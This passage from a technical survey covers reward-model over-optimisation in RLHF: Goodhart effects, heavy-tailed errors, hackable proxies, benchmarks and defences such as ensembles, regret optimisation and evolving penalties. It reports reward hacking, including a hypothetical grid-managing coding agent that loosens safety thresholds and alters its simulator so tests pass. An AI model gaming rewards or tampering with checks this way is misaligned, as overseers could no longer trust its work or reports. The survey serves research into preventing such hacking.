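| Extremal | Optimisation leaves the range where score and quality were related | Summaries 250 nats from the starting model |
| Causal | The optimiser raises something that accompanies quality without producing it | A robot hand that blocks the camera's view |
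| Adversarial | An agent with other aims exploits the measure | People who breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones |

Extremal effects can arise in two ways. A fitted rule may omit terms that are too small to notice in the training data but become important outside it. Or the relationship itself may change, as when the wind exceeds the speed a gauge was built for and the gauge reads too low. *Embedded Agency* likens regressional effects to interpolation and extremal effects to extrapolation. Extremal effects are harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

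Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate causal effects. Informative answers are often long and often good, so a critic may learn to reward length. A policy can then raise its score by adding words that carry no information.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* attributes the fall in its curves mainly to extremal effects, and the early gap between proxy and gold reward to regressional ones. In its extrapolation, new rounds of labelling reduce only the damage from extremal effects. The paper expects no adversarial effects because its models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately.

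The wrong-drawer error fits none of these kinds neatly. Robometer overrated moving the wrong drawer even in the starting policy's own attempts, so the error did not require unfamiliar behaviour, and it was too systematic to be noise. It is closest to a causal effect, since a moving drawer often accompanies success. The categories help in choosing a remedy, but whether quality falls depends on the covariance of quality and error.

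### Errors with heavy tails

The argument about independent noise assumed that very large errors are extremely rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$, as with returns on financial investments. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a critic's scores are heavy-tailed under the starting policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high average scores at arbitrarily small KL divergence from it.

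They construct such a policy by taking all the outputs that score above a threshold $t$ and raising their total probability to $c/t$. Those outputs then contribute at least $c$ to the average score, however high the threshold is. If their original probability was $p$, the cost is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c}{t\,p}.$$

With a heavy tail, $\log(1/p)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the cost shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises.

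Suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$, and the policy raises it to $c/t$, with $c = 10$. With a threshold of 1,000, the probability of those outputs rises from one in a billion to 1%, which adds 15 to the average score and moves the policy 0.15 nats. With a threshold of a million, the new probability is 0.001%, and the same gain of 15 moves the policy 0.0003 nats. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 15 would require moving the policy at least 112 nats.

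The policy with the higher threshold behaves like the starting policy 99.999% of the time, so its true quality hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that the change in the average of any light-tailed quantity goes to zero as the policy's distance from the starting policy does. If true quality is light-tailed and the critic's errors make its scores heavy-tailed, the score can rise without limit while quality stays where it was. This result doesn't assume that error and quality are independent.

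The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. A policy gradient learns from sampled outputs, and in practice an output with a probability of $10^{-18}$ would never be sampled. An optimiser that follows the critic's gradient doesn't need to sample such an output by chance. The theorem also has little bearing on policies for which both the score and the distance grow large, which Kwa and colleagues consider the likelier result of ordinary training.

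They show a similar effect when answers are selected for scoring above a threshold. Suppose 10% of answers have a quality of 5 and the rest 0, and the critic's score is the quality plus an independent error that is always at least 1 and exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$.

| Minimum score | Share of selected answers that are good |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| 6 | 96% |
| 10 | 47% |
| 20 | 21% |
| 100 | 11% |

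A score of 6 nearly always comes from a good answer with a small error. A score of 100 requires an enormous error, which a bad answer is almost as likely to have as a good one. Heavy-tailed errors can therefore make average quality rise and then fall as the score threshold increases, even if the errors are unrelated to quality. But such errors can't push average quality below its starting level, because a better answer is always at least as likely to pass the threshold as a worse one.

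In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The table shows the weak form. Neither form occurs when errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues prove that in that case, if quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

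### Whether real critics meet these assumptions

Independence is hard to replace with a weaker condition. Kwa and colleagues consider a critic whose errors average zero at every level of quality. Quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For mediocre answers, with a quality between −1 and 1, the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. All other answers get exactly the score they deserve. A score of 10 is then far more likely to come from a mediocre answer with a large error than from an answer whose quality really is 10, so extreme selection returns mediocre answers. (The paper gives their limiting quality as 0. It should be 1, because an answer at the top of the mediocre range needs a slightly smaller error, but the point stands.)

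Errors can also be largest for the worst outputs, which makes optimisation more harmful. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, average quality starts at 1, and an output of quality $V$ has an error above $x$ with probability $e^{-V(x^{k}-1)}$ for $x$ above 1, so large errors are more likely when quality is low. Among outputs that score above a high threshold $m$, average quality is about $1/m^k$. With $k=2$ and a threshold of 100, it falls to 0.0001. Over all outputs, the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^k$, which is a heavy tail for any $k$. With $k=3$ the tail is less heavy, but average quality at the same threshold falls further, to 0.000001. When errors depend on quality in this way, a less heavy tail can do more harm.

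To test the tails of real score distributions, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model with the larger one. The smaller model's scores, and the larger model's scores for the Llama answers, roughly followed a bell curve. The larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

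They also searched for high-scoring text with a method designed to find jailbreaks. The best sequence scored 2.24, but its probability under the chat model was about $e^{-1340}$. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have moved 13 nats from the chat model and raised the average score by less than 0.03. The search therefore found no way to get a huge score from this critic while staying close to the chat model.

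The evidence is limited. We can learn little from a sample of 30,000 about events rarer than one in 30,000, and the search covered a tiny part of more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. The tests measured whole scores, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. Both models are small and old by the standards of 2026.

If the results for open reward models are typical, heavy tails don't explain the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think it is more likely that errors depend on quality, though they note that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones. Training image generators on the aesthetic score pushed their ImageReward score well below where it started, which also suggests that errors depend on quality. If ImageReward tracks quality at all, errors independent of quality could not have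 caused this drop under ideal reweighting.

### Why nearly every proxy can be hacked

A stronger guarantee would be that raising the proxy never lowers the true reward, whatever route the optimiser takes. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if it and the true reward rank any two policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise.

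In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because each rewarded room is worth at least as much as the kitchen. Ignoring differences in value can also be safe. If the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the other two rooms above cleaning the kitchen alone.

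The safe cases disappear once the robot can act at random. Under the proxy that ignores the kitchen, a robot that cleans only the attic, on 50% of days, gets a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 0.5. A robot that cleans the attic on 40% of days and the kitchen every day gets a proxy reward of 0.4 and a true reward of 1.4, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies includes every small change to some policy's probabilities, an unhackable proxy either ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does or treats them all as equal. A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so unless one of these holds, some small change in those frequencies raises the proxy's value while lowering the true value. The result still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered.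 A language model's probabilities can vary continuously, so its critic would have to rank policies perfectly to be unhackable.

Useful unhackable proxies do exist for a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition for this, requiring that the policies' action frequencies not all lie on one line. With two policies, for instance, a proxy can only agree with the true ranking, reverse it or rank the two equally.

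Skalse and colleagues call the definition "arguably too strict". A single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if training would never move from one to the other, so a hackable proxy may never be hacked. Virtually every learned critic is hackable by this definition, so it can't be used to tell good critics from bad ones.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a more practical definition. It considers proxies that correlate with the true reward under a starting policy, and counts optimisation as reward hacking only if the optimised policy has a lower true reward than the starting one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict. The three-answer chatbot would not count as hacking, because its quality starts at 0.33 and ends at 0.70, although stopping earlier would have been better.

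### Small average error, large regret

Developers usually judge a critic by its average error on test data. Even when that error is tiny, a policy trained against the critic can have large regret, meaning that its true quality falls far short of the best available.

Suppose 999 in 1,000 of the starting policy's answers have a quality of 0.5, and the critic scores them correctly. The remaining one is persuasive nonsense with a quality of 0, but the critic scores it 1. The average error is 0.001, and a test set of 3,000 answers would contain about three such nonsense answers. An unrestrained optimiser produces only nonsense, so its regret is 0.5. If only one answer in a million were nonsense, the average error would be a thousand times smaller, but the regret would be the same.

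A limit on distance helps, but slowly.

| Share of nonsense at the start | Average error | Highest possible share after moving 1 nat | Distance at which all answers are nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 22% | 6.9 nats |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 10% | 13.8 nats |

Reducing the critic's error a thousandfold lets the policy move only 6.9 nats further from its starting model before it can fail completely. The most heavily optimised summaries of 2020 came from policies about 250 nats from their starting model.

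### How much information a safe critic would need

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an optimiser with no such limit. Their agent knows exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The designers fix the proxy in advance, and it scores only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. It could be a model trained on human comparisons.

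Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The first is the value of the best policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or of people's preferences. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little damage. The second is the value obtained by choosing the best reward function without any information about people's preferences, then optimising it with full knowledge of the environment. A highly capable robot that pursued an arbitrary goal might change the world beyond recognition. They assume that the second value is much lower than the first, and call performance catastrophic if it is below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two.

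Their main theorem states that a proxy can avoid catastrophe, on average, only if the information it carries about the true reward is at least

$$\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(V^\dagger \,\|\, \bar V + \bar\sigma/2\big).$$

Here $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of true reward when the agent pursues the arbitrary goal, and $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between two coin tosses with those chances of heads. The agent can bring about any particular outcome with probability at most $p_{\text{att}}$, averaged over environments.

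For intuition, suppose all outcomes are divided at random into a billion groups and the agent can reach only one group. The designers don't know which one when they build the proxy, so the highest-scoring outcome in nearly every group has to be safe. If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5 and $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ is one in a million, each group requires 9 bits, for a total of 9 billion bits. A choice between two outputs supplies at most one bit, so the designers would need at least 9 billion comparisons, whereas OpenAI's summarisation dataset had 64,832.

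The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one outcome reveals nothing about the others. But a learned critic is useful because it generalises from rated outputs to similar ones. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known clusters and all outcomes in a cluster have the same reward. The formula then uses the chance that the agent can reach a cluster at all. They argue that this chance can stay tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

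The number of bits required depends heavily on this argument. If a cluster held a billion outcomes, each independently attainable with probability one in a billion, the agent could reach the cluster 63% of the time, and the requirement would drop from 9 billion bits to 14 bits. The true figure depends on the structure of the world, which the theorem doesn't specify. Both versions also assume that knowing what is attainable gives no information about what people value.

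Marklund and colleagues illustrate the risk with a coding agent that manages an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Designers could patch either fault after finding it, but they can't list every such fault in advance.

The paper also has a more hopeful theorem, called "Goldilocks' Law". If the proxy is allowed to carry any amount of information above zero, however small, then some proxy and some limited strength of optimisation do better than the best uninformed policy. This requires only that some of the equally good-looking uninformed policies are in fact better than others. The theorem doesn't identify the right strength, and limiting optimisation also limits what the agent can achieve.

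### Errors that do no harm

Other errors have no effect on training, and some speed it up. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse policy-gradient training on one prompt, with exact gradients and rewards between −1 and 1. When the answers share no features, the rate at which training favours an answer $y$ is

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is its current probability and $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward.

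Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and all other answers have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. Training reinforces each answer at a rate equal to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which is 0.014 for the best answer and 0.37 for the mediocre one. Training therefore favours the mediocre answer 26 times as strongly. Once that answer dominates, the average is close to 0.8 and progress nearly stops. If a faulty critic instead gives the mediocre answer −1, the average is −0.98 and only the best answer gains probability.

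Shang and colleagues prove that the delay under the correct reward can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. The error saves time but doesn't improve the final answer. The result also depends on the mediocre answer and the best one being unrelated. If they share features, learning the mediocre one can help the policy find the best one.

Two kinds of error are usually harmless. If a wrong score is still below the policy's average, training suppresses the answer anyway, so the error does little harm unless that answer was the best one. A wrong score for an answer the starting policy almost never gives also has little effect, even with exact gradients. But the proof of this second claim requires the answer's probability to be exponentially small in the length of training, so the guarantee may not hold in a long enough run. The proof also assumes bounded rewards,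 which rules out heavy tails.

As the theory suggested, partial credit can hold training back. Shang and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to satisfy two constraints in each answer. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving a reward of 0.5 for each could lead the policy to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only answers that satisfied both could teach it both. In some cases, though, partial credit worked and the stricter reward failed.

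They also trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as the ground truth. A reward model's ranking accuracy poorly predicted how much the language model improved. Accuracy usually predicted improvement better when it excluded mistakes that are harmless according to the theory, but the correlation between the two stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The theory therefore explains why accuracy can mislead, but it does not yet provide a reliable replacement.

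### When an imperfect critic is safe to optimise

If a critic's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, a developer can optimise against it as hard as they like. The cases of over-optimisation suggest that learned critics seldom meet this condition, because length, flattery and a moving drawer all raised scores in ways that depended on the output.

Bounding the scores removes the danger from heavy tails, but not the danger from errors that favour bad outputs. It can also introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent that would ignore huge gains and losses if its designers capped the reward.

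Limiting how much likelier any output can become gives a more general guarantee, which holds whatever the critic's errors depend on. If no output becomes more than $C$ times as likely as in the test data, the critic's average error size on the new policy's outputs is at most $C$ times its average on the test data. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ and scores between 0 and 1, $C$ is at most $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 7.4 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$.

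Best-of-$n$ makes no output more than $n$ times as likely, so $C$ is at most $n$. The critic can give wrong scores to both the answer it chooses and the one a perfect critic would choose, so the expected loss compared with a perfect critic is at most $2n$ times the critic's average error on the starting policy's answers. If that average error is 0.001, best-of-16 has an expected loss of at most 0.032. If it is 0.1, the bound is 3.2, which guarantees nothing on a scale from 0 to 1.

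Beyond such bounds, the safety of further optimisation depends on how score and quality are related among the current policy's outputs. While their covariance is positive, slightly stronger optimisation still raises average quality under ideal reweighting. The covariance can change sign as the policy changes, as it did in the three-answer example between $\beta = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.05$, so measuring it before training isn't enough to show whether later optimisation will be safe.

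## Testing a critic and defending it against optimisation

Developers want to know whether a critic is safe to optimise against before they pay for a full training run. Benchmarks offer a cheap test by measuring how often the critic scores a known good answer above known bad ones.

### What a benchmark measures

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished messages that people had written to chatbots. For most prompts, the critic scores four answers and gets a point if it scores the only correct one highest. Guessing earns 25%. The prompts test factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and obeying exact instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

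Each prompt in a sixth group has several right answers, as in "Name a color of the rainbow". The critic must score every right answer above every wrong one, and it does better on the test if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones. Suppose a critic gives "red" 3.0, "green" 1.0 and "brown" 0.5. The order is acceptable, but the critic scores red 2.0 above green and green only 0.5 above brown, so training would mainly teach the policy to answer "red".

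The best critic that Malik and colleagues list scored 84.1% overall, with 98.4% for judging whether answers stay on topic and 66.3% for judging whether they follow exact instructions. Leading critics scored about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the original RewardBench.

### Why a high score may not give a good policy

Malik and colleagues tested whether their benchmark predicts how well a critic performs in two uses. For one, they had 113 critics each choose the best of 16 answers from a fixed policy, on tasks including mathematics, coding and factual questions. Critics' benchmark scores correlated strongly with the quality of the answers they chose (0.87).

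Benchmark scores were a much poorer guide to how well critics worked in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained one model with PPO against 17 critics. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training and about 60 after training against critics whose benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Critics built from a different base model, or trained on different prompts, produced much worse policies, even though some were near the top of the benchmark. They therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring critic's recipe to their own model instead of using the finished critic.

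Part of the contrast may come from how far each method moves the policy. Choosing the best of 16 answers moves it by a KL divergence of at most 1.8 nats and never produces an answer that the original policy couldn't write. PPO can train the policy to produce outputs that no benchmark contains.

Other papers also find that benchmark scores can be a poor guide to which critic will train the best policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top critics of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse policies. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found RewardBench scores useful overall, but they did not always identify the critic that trained the best policy. It also describes a 7-billion-parameter reward model that led the policy to write longer and longer answers, while one with 72 billion parameters kept their length stable. Discounting harmless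 mistakes usually makes ranking accuracy a better predictor of policy quality, as Shang and colleagues found, but the correlation can still be weak.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example. It compared two generative reward models, which are language models that write an analysis of two answers before choosing one. The two models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks. The team used each to train a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter policy. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but on outside tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

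The written analyses suggested a reason. When someone's presentation has gone badly, a judge might correctly prefer a kind reply but cite its bullet points as the reason. Lai and colleagues measured how often a correct choice came with a reason that didn't match a reference explanation. The table shows results for two of the benchmarks, HelpSteer3 and RewardBench 2. Its last two rows are versions of Qwen3-14B with further training.

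| Judge | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Accuracy, RewardBench 2 | Wrong reason, HelpSteer3 | Wrong reason, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 88.5% | 59.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 87.9% | 40.0% | 20.1% |
| Trained on choices only | 75.5% | 88.1% | 46.9% | 29.0% |
| Trained on choices and reasons | 76.3% | 92.0% | 29.2% | 14.6% |

Training a judge on choices alone raised its accuracy slightly but made wrong reasons more common. Rewarding the judge only when both its choice and its reason were right made wrong reasons less common, and policies trained with such judges did better on science, coding, instruction-following and general tasks.

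The explanation is plausible, because a policy can add bullet points without making its responses kinder. But RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B also differ in size and training, so comparing them can't establish the cause. Gemini 3 Pro both prepared the reference explanations and decided whether a judge's reason matched them, so the figures partly measure agreement with Gemini. A judge's stated reason may also differ from what determined its choice.

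### Several critics

A critic's errors can come from mistaken ratings, too few ratings, or outputs unlike any that people rated. A defence that only reprocesses the existing ratings can limit the damage from the last two, but it can't correct a mistake that the raters share, because nothing in the data marks it as a mistake.

Christiano and colleagues averaged the scores of three critics in 2017, but one critic that scores an output far too high can raise the average. More conservative rules use the lowest score or subtract a penalty when the critics disagree.

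| | Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Critic 3 | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strange answer | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Ordinary good answer | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The average ranks the strange answer above the ordinary one, and both conservative rules reverse that order. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) found that using ensembles conservatively reduced over-optimisation.

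Disagreement among critics is a useful warning where data are scarce, because critics that fit the same ratings can still score an unfamiliar answer differently. It gives no warning when every critic has learned the same mistake from the raters, such as a preference for long answers. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not end it, because their members shared errors.

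### Caution without too much pessimism

A developer with a single critic can also be cautious by assuming that its scores are wrong in the most harmful way. Suppose a critic scores three answers 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, and its errors may add up to at most 0.5. If a policy always gives the top answer, its true score could be as low as 0.3. If it splits its answers evenly between the top two, its average score is 0.6 according to the critic and 0.35 in the worst case. An optimiser that maximises the worst-case score therefore chooses the even split.

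Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) argue in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is too pessimistic. They instead minimise the worst possible regret, where regret is the gap between the policy's reward and the reward of the best policy under the same true scores. The even split has a worst regret of 0.45, which occurs if the top answer really deserves 1.3, because the best policy would then earn 1.3 and the even split only 0.85. Always giving the top answer has a worst regret of 0.10, which occurs if the runner-up deserves 0.9. Giving the top answer 90% of the time and the runner-up 10% lowers the worst regret to 0.09, the smallest possible.

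In general, if $\hat r_i$ is the critic's score for answer $i$, $\pi_i$ is the answer's probability and $\delta$ is the error budget, the worst regret is

$$\delta + \max_i\big(\hat r_i - \delta\pi_i\big) - \sum_i \pi_i \hat r_i.$$

The maximum is large when the policy rarely gives an answer the critic scores highly. With a tiny budget, the best policy always gives the top answer, and with a huge budget it gives all answers about equally often.

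Wang and colleagues prove that if the critic ranks every answer correctly, minimising regret gives a true quality at least as high as maximising the worst case does. But if the critic ranks a flattering answer first because raters liked flattery, minimising regret still gives that answer the largest share.

A language model has too many possible answers to list, so in training the method uses a sample of them. It adds a bonus to each answer's score, and the bonus is larger for high-scoring answers that the policy seldom gives. The budget grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, on the assumption that the critic's errors grow too.

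The team tested this on a chat model with half a billion parameters, using one reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the gold standard. Each row averages five runs and shows the point where gold reward was highest.

| Method | Gold reward | Proxy reward | Distance (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| Group Relative Policy Optimization | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| Average of several critics | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
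| Average minus disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| Maximising the worst case | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Minimising regret | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |

Minimising regret gave the best peak. Maximising the worst case did worse than having no defence, as did both ensembles, although ensemble results from 2023 were more encouraging. The team used one small set-up and its own versions of the rival methods. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of pairs, far more often than critics usually agree with people, which favours a method that relies on the critic's ranking.

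Setting the budget relied on a stronger reward model, which developers may not have. Minimising regret raised peak quality, but with all the methods, quality could still fall once the policy had moved far enough. Like ensembles, minimising regret protects against errors from scarce data and unfamiliar outputs.

### Updating the critic during training

New ratings of the policy's current outputs address the problem of unfamiliar outputs more directly, because they train the critic on how people judge what the policy now produces. In 2017, they stopped the Pong agent's endless rallies. But collecting them is a continuing expense, and they don't help when people misjudge the new outputs too, as they did with the robot hand that blocked the camera.

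*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to update a reward model without new ratings. It describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy learned to include apologies and kept doing so until training collapsed. A frozen reward model keeps giving such answers high scores, however common they become.

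The critic R2M takes as input both the text and the policy's hidden states, which are the numbers the policy computes internally for each token. Its developers had sorted some answers by hand into reward hacking and ordinary answers, and found that hidden states were less alike between the two groups (average similarity 0.45) than within either group (0.67 and 0.75).

After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt, treats them as winner and loser, and trains on them with the Bradley–Terry loss. A second term in the loss widens the differences between scores. The update changes only the final scoring layer and a small layer that reads the hidden states, so it takes little compute.

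The weakness is that the critic supplies its own labels. If it overrates apologies, it picks an apologetic answer as the winner, and training on that choice can strengthen the error. The table shows tests of this, all run with the same policy-gradient algorithm. The chat figures are length-corrected win rates for an 8-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones.

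| Critic | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Scoring layer updated, no hidden states | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| Hidden states, no updates | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Training on the critic's own labels without the hidden states improved chat but made summaries worse, so the worry is justified. R2M, which uses the hidden states, improved both. Its accuracy on held-back comparisons was also higher, at 78.6% against 72.3% for the original critic, which suggests that the hidden states contain information about quality. However, Huang and colleagues use the apologies only as an illustration and don't measure whether R2M would have prevented them. R2M aims to keep the critic up to date as the policy changes, and it has no source of information that could correct the raters' mistakes.

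### Penalties for habits that appear during training

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to write short stories that a reward model would score highly. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Another policy, trained to score highly on a model of clinical psychologists' preferences, began about 60% of its counselling replies with "Okay".

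The Dynalize defence looks for such habits during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and looks for undesirable patterns in the answers that training is reinforcing. It can then write one new penalty, such as a rule against opening with "Okay". A smaller model checks every new answer against the current penalties and subtracts 0.5 from the reward for each match. The system drops a penalty once the sampled answers no longer trigger it.

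The table gives scores on outside benchmarks for counselling and creative writing, which use different scales.

| Training | Best score | Score after 200 steps | Reward model's score near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

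The penalties lowered the reward model's score but raised the benchmark results. They slowed the decline but did not stop it. In counselling, the rating for natural replies free of formulaic phrases rose the most, from 2.52 to 3.66. Four other ratings rose by 0.19 to 0.35.

The system can detect repetition by reading many answers together. Repetition also made ChatGPT's goblins irritating. In the counselling task, the policy continued its own conversations so that the reward model had access to the policy's earlier replies, but this did not prevent hacking.

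The team also tried to repair the reward model by adding about 15,000 comparisons to the original 30,000 or so. Each new comparison paired a high-scoring answer that triggered no penalty with one that did. The policy then exploited mostly different habits, and its benchmark score again rose and then fell. The old and new reward models were 78.5% and 78.6% accurate on test comparisons, so that test didn't show which habits each one rewarded. People had not rated the added pairs, so the experiment doesn't show that fresh human ratings would fail in the same way.

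Unlike an ensemble, this defence uses a judgement from outside the ratings. It could therefore penalise something that raters wrongly liked, such as flattery, but the language model may not identify it as a fault, since model-written criteria for supportiveness have rewarded flattery. Penalties are also applied only after a habit becomes visible, so a habit that looks like good work may never be penalised.

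### Doing without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on human comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. It uses the fact that under a KL penalty, the best policy and its reward determine each other: $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$. The term with $Z$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss, leaving

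$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

The policy thus acts as its own reward model, and an answer's reward depends on how much likelier it has become.

This needs one fewer network but still relies on a proxy, because the loss is fitted to a limited set of ratings. The loss also depends only on the two answers in each pair. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the preferred answer's probability falls from 2% to 1%, and the rejected answer's falls from 1% to 0.1%. The loss improves from 0.69 to 0.62, although the policy now gives the preferred answer half as often. The 1.9 percentage points that the two answers lost have gone to answers outside the pair. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues found that direct methods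 over-optimise too.

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares how well explicit and implicit reward models rank new answers. An explicit reward model scores answers with a separate layer, while an implicit one scores them using the policy's probabilities, as in DPO. The team trained both kinds from the same six language models on the same comparisons. The explicit models were usually more accurate on ordinary test answers and on paraphrased or translated ones. On mathematics and code, which were absent from the training data, the implicit models did about as well or better.

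Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to the implicit model's greater dependence on exact wording. An explicit model scores the network's internal representation of an answer, which can be similar for two sentences with the same meaning. An implicit model adds up the log-probabilities of the particular tokens in the answer, so training it to prefer "the film was great" may not raise the score of "I loved the movie", and can even lower it.

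They also tested whether an implicit model does worse because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained one to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. It picked the valid route 99.3% of the time but couldn't produce any, so it could recognise good answers without being able to write them.

These results measure ranking accuracy, which is a poor predictor of what happens under optimisation, so they don't show which approach over-optimises sooner. In the experiments by Malik and colleagues, a DPO model trained on the same preference data averaged 60.3 on the nine tasks. PPO with a well-matched reward model usually did about as well, and the best PPO run did better.
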